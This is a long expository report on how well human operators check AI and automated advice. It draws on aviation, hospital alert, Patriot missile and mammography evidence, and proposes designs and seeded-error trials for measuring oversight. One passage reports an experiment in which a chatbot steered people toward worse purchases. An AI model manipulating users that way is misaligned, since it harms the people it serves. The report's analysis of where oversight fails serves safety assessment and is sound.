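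The earlier study by Haslbeck and colleagues suggests that the American minimum of three landings in 90 days may not be enough to maintain precise hand-flying. In a simulated approach, 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the licensing limits, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, roughly three times the minimum rate, while the first officers had averaged 16.6. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a larger aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

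What people practise matters as much as how often they practise. In Casner and colleagues' failure tests, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have trained for only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

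Practice takes time, and people lose some of the AI's benefits while they work without it. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation with the strong checker could commit to catching at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed, but the extra practice and training would raise its total costs by about 15 per cent. With the weaker checkers, the commitment would add nothing to total costs because the organisation already maintains enough skill. Bainbridge similarly argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they give operators so little to do.

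According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, many airlines discourage or forbid practising manual flying on ordinary flights, and pilots worry that any deviation will show up in their flight data. Some workers want more practice than their managers allow. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual.

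Suppose the tank's owner hides the network's reading on one transfer in ten and has the operator judge the level from the float gauge and camera picture. With 200 transfers a year and five operators, each operator gets four unaided transfers a year. This adds little risk, especially with the automatic trip as a safeguard, but it is not much practice. It also trains operators only to judge the level, not to notice when the network is wrong. The network is wrong on 1 per cent of transfers, so a wrong reading would occur during the 20 yearly practice transfers only about once in five years, and the operator would not see it. To practise recognising the network's errors, the operators would also need drills in which the screen shows a false level.

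## Time, authority and wrong overrides

A tank operator who suspects that the network is wrong, and still has the skill to judge the level, still has to act on that suspicion and close the valve in time. Suppose operators notice 90 per cent of wrong readings, act on 80 per cent of their doubts, and close the valve in time 95 per cent of the times they try. They then stop about 68 per cent of the errors, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 3.2. A test that measured only noticing would give a factor of 10.

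### What stops a doubtful operator

Time is the simplest obstacle. An operator who has 20 minutes to respond and needs 8 to reach and close a valve must decide within 12. Responding to a doubt also takes longer than responding to an alarm, because the operator first has to find out whether the doubt is justified.

The operator also needs a practical way to act. On some sites, the operator may be able to reject a reading on the screen, but only a supervisor can stop the pump.

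Production pressure discourages operators from stopping the pump even when they can. A delayed delivery costs money and everyone knows who delayed it, while a prevented overflow goes unrecorded. An operator who stops the pump ten times and prevents one accident may appear in the site's records as someone who caused ten delays.

Requiring operators to justify rejecting a reading, but not confirming one, also discourages dissent. An operator may have a sound suspicion but be unable to explain it, especially when the screen shows 97 per cent confidence.

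Finally, earlier false alarms can make people dismiss a real one. Suppose the tank has software that warns the operator whenever the network's reading disagrees with the volume delivered. If 19 warnings in 20 are false, the operator may close the real one without reading it. Hospitals have collected the most data on this problem.

### Override rates in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug interactions. These alerts typically come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but they are also advisory. A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it and prescribing the drug anyway.

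*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55 to 96 per cent. The review is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, but an earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a higher rate of 90 per cent.

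These rates could mean that doctors think for themselves, or that they have stopped reading. Much depends on how many alerts deserve attention. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers examined 382 alerts about drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and judged only 7.3 per cent clinically relevant. The share is probably higher for other drugs. The table uses it to compare two imaginary doctors who each receive 1,000 alerts, 73 of them relevant:

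| | Doctor who reads the alerts | Doctor who dismisses them at random |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 800 | 800 |
| Relevant alerts overridden | 0 | 58 |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 93% |
| Share of relevant alerts missed | 0% | 80% |

Both doctors override 80 per cent of alerts. The second doctor is useless as a check, yet 93 per cent of that doctor's overrides are appropriate, because most alerts are irrelevant. To judge how doctors respond to alerts, a hospital needs to know the share of relevant alerts they dismiss, shown in the last row.

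Studies differ widely on how often reviewers consider doctors' alert overrides appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63 to 100 per cent for drug allergies and 0 to 95 per cent for drug interactions. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. These wide ranges probably reflect differences in the alerts and the reviewers' criteria as well as in the doctors.

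Inappropriate overrides can put patients at serious risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 158 inappropriate. Of these, 45 put patients at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure and 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

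The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts because they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss the ones that could prevent harm. This explanation is plausible, but few researchers have measured alert fatigue directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined it in a measurable way.

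Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should raise override rates for all types of alert. If doctors wrongly dismiss mainly one type, they may be misjudging that danger, and explaining it more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses below an established baseline. A tank owner could do the same with the discrepancy warnings if someone measured the baseline when the software was new.

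Hospitals can also make an alert harder to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54 per cent and reminders 1 per cent. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so these percentages are not directly comparable. A mandatory alert also prevents the doctor from correcting the software's mistakes, such as blocking a drug that the patient needs.

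### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, although in both cases people had the authority to prevent the loss.

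The British board of inquiry published its findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. By comparison, Bridges and colleagues want a chemical plant's control room to have more than 5 minutes to respond.

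If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting could also have killed them if the missile had been real.

The battery's crew had little independent evidence. They sent the radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The software also treated a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so this check repeated part of the software's reasoning. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

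John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the shootdowns, describes the second one in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18.

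The standby setting had been the human check, and the director removed it without realising. Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Faas and colleagues explain, he had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because he either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns were about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent. An operator deciding whether to believe a particular classification needs to know the 18 per cent figure, but weeks of uneventful operation suggest a rate closer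 to one in 20,000.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying targets, but this information never reached operator training, where crews practised "rote drills" instead. The Army also acknowledged, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

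The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, and the Army later taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. That was an improvement, but when DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, assessed a 2013 software version, it still found training inadequate for complex engagements. More control also has limits. Hawley notes that operators who had to approve every shot in a mass missile attack could not keep up.

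### Rejecting correct advice

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Until then, the system had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm on that occasion.

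The Air Force's caution was understandable, because 18 per cent of engagements hit friendly aircraft. But people can lose trust in a machine even when it is still better than the alternative, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on accuracy. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

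People don't normally start out averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. This fits reasonably well with the finding on aversion, which concerns people who have seen the algorithm fail. A tank operator might accept all of an algorithm's advice for a year and then, after one well-publicised misreading, start rejecting good advice as well as bad.

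Whether wrong rejections matter depends on what they cause. The illustration below applies the earlier formula for the chance of harm to 10,000 recommendations, of which 1 per cent are wrong. The person overrides 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 1 per cent of the correct ones, and every uncorrected error and every mistaken override causes equal harm:

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
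| AI is right (9,900) | 9,801, no harm | 99 harmful events |
| AI is wrong (100) | 40 harmful events | 60, harm prevented |

There would be 100 harmful events if the person could not override the AI, and there are 139 when they can, so the person makes the system less safe despite catching most of the AI's errors. To reduce harm, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, and they are only 60 times as likely. If the AI were wrong 10 per cent of the time, the threshold would be 9 times.

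If each mistaken override did only a tenth as much harm as an uncorrected error, the total would fall to the equivalent of about 50 harmful events, half the number without the person. In the tank example, stopping the pump needlessly causes a delay, while keeping it running against correct advice can cause an overflow. The owner should therefore assess the two kinds of override separately. This is harder where neither choice is always safe, as when the driver takes over on black ice.

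Experiments suggest that people often make an accurate system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

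These averages cover very different tasks, and the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used older AI systems. The experiments also mostly measured overall performance, whereas a safety assessment depends on particular errors. A person who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the few errors that would kill someone.

### Who takes the blame

An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, saying he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

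In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France 447.

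If Elish is right, a nominal human check can make a system less safe over time, because an organisation that has blamed the operator has less reason to repair the design. The argument rests mainly on case studies, which can show that this happens but not how often. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) provides some experimental support. Its title states the main result, which is based on participants' judgements of written crash descriptions involving cars with shared control. But people may judge imaginary crashes differently from how courts or inquiries judge real ones.

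Official investigators do not always blame the operator. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. It listed contributory factors from the software's classification criteria to the planning of flight routes. Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

The main reply to Elish is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for a decision. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The earlier experiment did not find this effect in professional pilots.

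The kind of accountability matters. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to explain their decision process to an audience whose views they do not know. People who learn only afterwards that they must justify themselves tend to defend what they did. A reprimand after an accident resembles the second case, at least for the person who receives it.

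The two positions are compatible, because holding operators responsible can make them check the float gauge more carefully but does not give them a gauge, a reachable valve or another ten minutes. A tank owner could reasonably hold operators accountable for making the comparison and reporting any discrepancy, but holding them accountable for every overflow would also punish those who could not have prevented it.

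## Designs that keep the human's judgement independent

In the earlier example with camera pictures, the operators' miss rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent because they struggled with the same pictures as the network, and to 60 per cent when they also saw its wrong answer. A designer can influence these rates by changing what operators see first and where their evidence comes from. Hiding the network's answer until the operator has judged could at best bring the miss rate from 60 back to 30 per cent, which raises the risk reduction factor from 1.7 to 3.3. Reducing it from 30 to 10 per cent requires evidence that remains reliable in the cases where the network fails.

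### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

For the tank, the operator would type in the level they read from the camera picture before the screen showed the network's reading. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

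In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such features on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Other groups had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

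| Design | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Implied risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 2.0 |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 1.1 |
| Cognitive forcing (all three features) | 27% | 1.4 |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the AI's wrong suggestion. It didn't lower overall accuracy, which was about the same in both groups with AI. But the three forcing features did not differ significantly in effect, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay.

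Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. An owner who chose the tank's screen by asking operators which one they preferred might pick the weaker barrier. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and the other participants showed no reliable improvement on the full task.

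Fogliato and colleagues tested the decide-first design on professionals in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent. On findings where experts rarely disagree, the first group was right in 62 per cent of the cases that the AI got wrong, and the second in 66 per cent. That difference is within the margin of error and, if real, would raise the risk reduction factor only from 2.6 to 2.9.

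The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, about 5 per cent of those on which they disagreed with the AI. Revising so rarely protects patients from the AI's mistakes, but it also wastes much of the AI's help, and in this study the AI was more accurate than the radiologists.

Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation seems to change how much they rely on the AI more than how well they tell its good advice from its bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reaches roughly this conclusion after reanalysing an experiment in which some people predicted a risk before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the effect of AI recommendations themselves, which shifted people's decision criterion without improving their sensitivity.

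Some later studies found no benefit. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who wrote their own response before seeing the AI's were no better protected from its fabrications. They also relied on the AI more when they didn't have to write first, possibly because they had found that step tiring. If that result holds for control rooms, an owner who makes operators judge first on one transfer in ten may weaken the check on the other nine.

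In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. They went along with it 72 per cent of the time. Warning them as the chatbot steered them reduced this to 54 per cent. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they went along 63 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without a warning. Requiring people to respond therefore does not necessarily make them think, at least in a long conversation.

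A milder option is to have the AI describe what it detects without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI gave only descriptive flags, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without it. The tank's screen could show "surface near the upper weld" and omit "continue filling".

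### Evidence that the AI has not touched

Judging first doesn't help an operator whose only evidence is the picture that caused the network's error. In the earlier foam example, adding a separate float gauge raised the operator's risk reduction factor from 2 to 10.

A float gauge restores the independence of the human's judgement only for the errors it can reveal. It can expose a wrong level, for example, but not a leaking flange. Ghanem makes the same point about software, where conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots but can catch only the classes of fault they cover.

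The gauge reading and the network's estimate also have to stay separate on the operator's display. If the control system combines them into one "best estimate", or hides gauge readings that it classifies as implausible, the operator no longer has two independent sources of information, even though the tank has two sensors. The operator sees a single source that is partly influenced by the network's output.

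No trial has directly measured how much a separate channel improves a person's check on AI, and some of the evidence in earlier sections is discouraging. Skitka's students and the airline pilots with a lagging altimeter mostly went wrong even though a correct instrument was available. Owners therefore have to make people use the second source. The simplest way is to combine the two designs, so that the operator enters the gauge reading before the network's answer appears. This requires buying and testing another instrument, and adds perhaps a minute to each transfer.

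### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast cancer screening provides the largest body of evidence on human judgement alongside AI. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so one can catch what the other misses. If either finds the mammogram suspicious, a consensus conference that includes both of them and a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

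Researchers have added AI to double reading in different ways. Lund University describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which the AI sorted mammograms and marked suspicious areas. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a system used in Germany whose two features appeared at different times. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results while they read.

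| Study | What the AI did | What the radiologists saw, and when |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two | Marks on suspicious areas, as an aid to finding cancers |
| PRAIM (the German study) | Tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as normal and picked out highly suspicious ones | The "normal" tag in the worklist before reading; an alert only after they had judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be unsuspicious |
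| ScreenTrustCAD | Read every mammogram as an additional reader | Nothing during their own reading; mammograms that the AI scored above a threshold went to the consensus conference |

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women were detected in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44 per cent less reading work in the AI group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Comparing them between the two groups shows whether the extra detections came with fewer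 misses.

HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Epocrates reports that screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. The whole screening process, treated as a barrier against missed cancer, therefore had a risk reduction factor of about 5.1 with AI and 3.8 without.

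PRAIM was larger but not randomised, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. It covered 461,818 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues reported detection rates of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. The alerts led to the detection of 204 cancers, though the second radiologist might have found some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected about half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they were not simply deferring to the AI.

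These alerts are a form of judgement before disclosure, but the AI checks the radiologist rather than the reverse, catching errors after the radiologist has committed to a view. The "normal" tag is closer to the tank operator's problem, because the radiologist sees the AI's result first and has to notice if it is wrong.

PRAIM provides only weak evidence on that question. The AI also assessed the control group's mammograms, but nobody saw the results. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms with a hidden "normal" tag, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891 tagged mammograms, or 1.3 per 10,000. Automation bias could explain the gap, and so could the shorter time radiologists spent on tagged mammograms (39 seconds on average, against 67 for the rest). But the counts are small and unadjusted, and radiologists recalled slightly more of the tagged women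 in the AI group, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking. PRAIM also did not report interval cancers, so nobody knows how many wrongly tagged cancers radiologists missed in either group.

These trials do not prove that a person can reliably confirm a single AI output. The screening process had protections that a lone operator lacks: radiologists saw the full image, many mammograms had a second reader, and nobody had to decide within minutes. The trials also measured the combined result of radiologists and AI, which can improve even if people catch almost none of the AI's errors. Suppose that, out of 100 cancers, radiologists working alone find 74. With an AI that marks 85, they accept 79 of the marks and find 2 of the 15 cancers it left unmarked. The total rises to 81, but the radiologists reduce the AI's omissions only from 15 to 13, a factor of 1.15.

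ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to testing independent judgement, since the AI could not influence the first readings. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI did at least as well as two radiologists. However, this design requires a skilled person to do the whole task every time, which removes much of the reason for buying the AI. The people at the consensus conference also eventually see which cases the AI flagged, so the bias may return at that stage.

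### Sending only uncertain cases to people

An AI can also handle the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to an operator. This reduces the operator's workload and makes errors less rare among the cases they check, but it does less to address errors that the operator and the AI share. If a network misreads 100 of 10,000 levels and refers the 1,000 it is least sure of, including 70 of the errors, the operator sees an error in 7 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent. People detect errors better when errors are more common.

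The other 30 errors never reach the operator. If r is the share of the AI's errors that it refers and m is the share of those that the person misses, the fraction that gets through is:

(1 − r) + r × m

If the AI refers 70 per cent of its errors to the operator (r = 0.7) and the operator misses 10 per cent of those (m = 0.1), 37 per cent of errors get through, a risk reduction factor of 2.7. A perfect operator would raise the factor only to 3.3. To reach a factor of 10, the AI would have to refer at least 90 per cent of its errors, which is difficult because classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

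Screening data suggest that this is a practical problem. Under MASAI's rule, a mammogram got a second reader only if the AI gave it the top score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the same software to past Norwegian mammograms. The software gave a 10 to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45 per cent of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share to 94 per cent for the cancers that people were already finding at screening, but did not change it for interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers had probably not yet appeared at screening, so not all the low scores were errors.

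Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that their AI tagged as normal. The detection rate would still be 16.7 per cent above the control group's, instead of 17.6 per cent, and recalls would fall by 15 per cent. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag would go undetected at screening, and if a fault made the AI confidently wrong about some new type of image, no human would check the images it wrongly tagged as normal.

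Statistical methods can set the referral threshold so that errors among the accepted cases stay below a chosen rate. Tan notes that this guarantee depends on the model staying the same and on future cases resembling the calibration sample, which a new lamp above the tank could change. Using several models and referring the cases on which they disagree doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models can make the same errors. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated.

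A better trigger for human review is missing evidence, which doesn't depend on the AI's confidence in its own output. In Tan's demonstration, engineers analysed part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but one of the tests needed to trust them was inconclusive, so the question went to an engineer, as the rules required. The equivalent for the tank would be to call the operator whenever the float gauge and the delivery record fail to confirm the network's reading, regardless of the network's confidence.

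### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether an output is right. They add reasons to the model's answer, such as a highlighted region or a list of factors, but don't change when people see the answer. If explanations worked, people would accept fewer answers blindly and so depend less on the model.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct readings that tank operators accept from 95 to 98 per cent, and the share of wrong readings they accept from 50 to 60 per cent. Because the network is nearly always right, the operators' average accuracy improves, but their risk reduction factor falls from 2 to 1.7.

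Other studies had similar results. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the participants who were right only 8 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong had all been given explanations. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first and then read an argument that the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who had not decided first. The researchers suspect that an argument addressing the person's own decision was persuasive enough to cancel the protection of deciding first.

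Some studies, however, suggest that specific designs can reduce overreliance on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), treat checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against reward. On this view, an explanation helps if it makes checking easier. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, perhaps because people had to work out the rest. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it less when it was wrong, though this can't help when the AI is confident in a wrong answer.

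These findings are compatible if some explanations give people something to check and others only give them reasons to agree. An operator can take a second to compare the petrol with a line on the camera picture showing where the network located the surface. A note that the reading is "consistent with 14 visual features" gives the operator nothing to compare. Even a good explanation shows the operator what the network used, but rarely what it overlooked.

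### A fixed limit beneath the operator

The remaining design leaves the human check as it is and adds another barrier after it. On the tank, this barrier is the level switch that closes the valve at 95 per cent. Tan describes similar advice from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who argue that if engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the surrounding system should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard.

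The advantage of this design is that engineers can estimate its PFD by the usual methods, without predicting how a tired person will react to a plausible number. It does not make the operator more independent of the network.

The limit is only as good as the requirement behind it. Tan distinguishes between a check that correctly applies a rule and a rule that captures what people need. If an engineer set the switch at 95 per cent but the tank has an overflow pipe at 93, petrol will run onto the ground even though the switch works perfectly. Other drawbacks are needless trips, the need for regular testing, and the temptation for operators to check less carefully because the switch is there.

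Many advisory systems have no equivalent of 95 per cent. No simple rule can detect when a radiologist's software has missed a tumour. Partial limits may still exist, such as a maximum dose on an infusion pump, which guards against a tenfold dosing error but not the choice of the wrong drug.

### Ranking the designs

The ranking below is based on evidence that a design stops wrong AI outputs from causing harm, not evidence that it raises average accuracy.

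| Rank | Design | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed limit beneath the operator | Failure data and established methods for calculating PFD | Needs a hazard that engineers can define in advance |
| 2 | Parallel reading with arbitration | A large randomised trial and other prospective studies in screening | No measured rate at which people catch the AI's errors |
| 3 | Judgement before disclosure | Controlled experiments, including one with professionals | Small or absent effects in several studies |
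| 4 | Separate evidence | Well-understood engineering of common causes | No direct trial with people, who may ignore the second source |
| 5 | Selective referral | Good average results in screening | Confident errors never reach a person |
| 6 | Explanations | A few experiments in which they made checking easier | Often raise acceptance of wrong advice |

The order of the second and third designs is debatable. The screening trials are far larger and measured real cancers. The forcing experiments are small, but they measured what people did when the AI was wrong, so an assessor who cares only about the conditional miss rate could reasonably swap the two designs.

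Separate evidence ranks fourth because few people have tested it, but it may well be the most effective way to improve the human check itself. A tank owner could test this fairly cheaply by showing operators the same pictures of foam with a wrong network reading, placing a float gauge beside the screen half the time, and counting how many errors they stop with and without the gauge.

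## Testing the human check and arguing for it in a safety case

To find out how much credit the operators deserve in daily work, the tank owner can run a seeded-error trial, mixing known AI errors into normal work at a chosen rate and counting how many the operators stop in time. Comparing operators with and without a float gauge would show only which screen is better.

### Running a seeded-error trial

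For the tank, a trial could work like this:

1. A test supervisor collects camera pictures of dangerously full tanks that the network read as safe.
2. During an ordinary transfer, the supervisor replaces the live picture and reading with one of these pairs, and sets the other instruments on the screen to match the pictured level.
3. The software records whether the operator questions the reading, whether they close the right valve, and how long this takes.
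4. When the operator closes the valve or the 20 minutes run out, the supervisor restores the live display.

The operator cannot see the real tank during the test, so the supervisor has to watch it, and the automatic trip must be working. A simulator avoids this risk, but operators in a simulator know it is a test.

An operator passes only by closing the right valve in time. Recording each step is still worthwhile because different failures need different remedies. Someone who spots the error but takes 25 minutes to close the valve needs a closer valve, not more training. The trial should also score responses to correct readings, because otherwise an operator who stopped every transfer would get full marks. Ghanem provides for this with matched controls that contain no flaw.

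The seeding rate affects the result because people catch common errors better than rare ones. If the network is wrong on 1 per cent of transfers and the owner seeds errors into another 10 per cent, operators see errors about 11 times as often. The owner can claim the resulting improvement only if seeding continues at that rate as part of normal work. If it stops after a month, operators will catch a smaller share of errors than the test measured.

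### Using the network's own errors

To measure the conditional miss rate, the trial has to use the network's own errors. These tend to come from foam and poor light, which make the picture hard for the operators to read too. It is easier to take any picture of a full tank and change the reading from 97 to 82 per cent, but most pictures are clear, so operators will often notice the error.

Suppose operators miss 6 of 30 altered readings (20 per cent) and 18 of 30 errors from the network itself (60 per cent). The risk reduction factor estimated from the altered readings is 5, but the factor against the network's own errors is only 1.7. Dividing the second miss rate by the first gives an estimate of 3 for the coincident-failure ratio, which measures how much more often the AI and the human fail together than they would if their failures were independent.

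Ghanem recommends reporting the ratio with a confidence interval, which here runs from about 1.4 to 6.5. The owner can conclude that the operators share some of the network's weaknesses, but not how many. They should base the credit on the 60 per cent, because the ratio may not reveal when operators defer to the screen.

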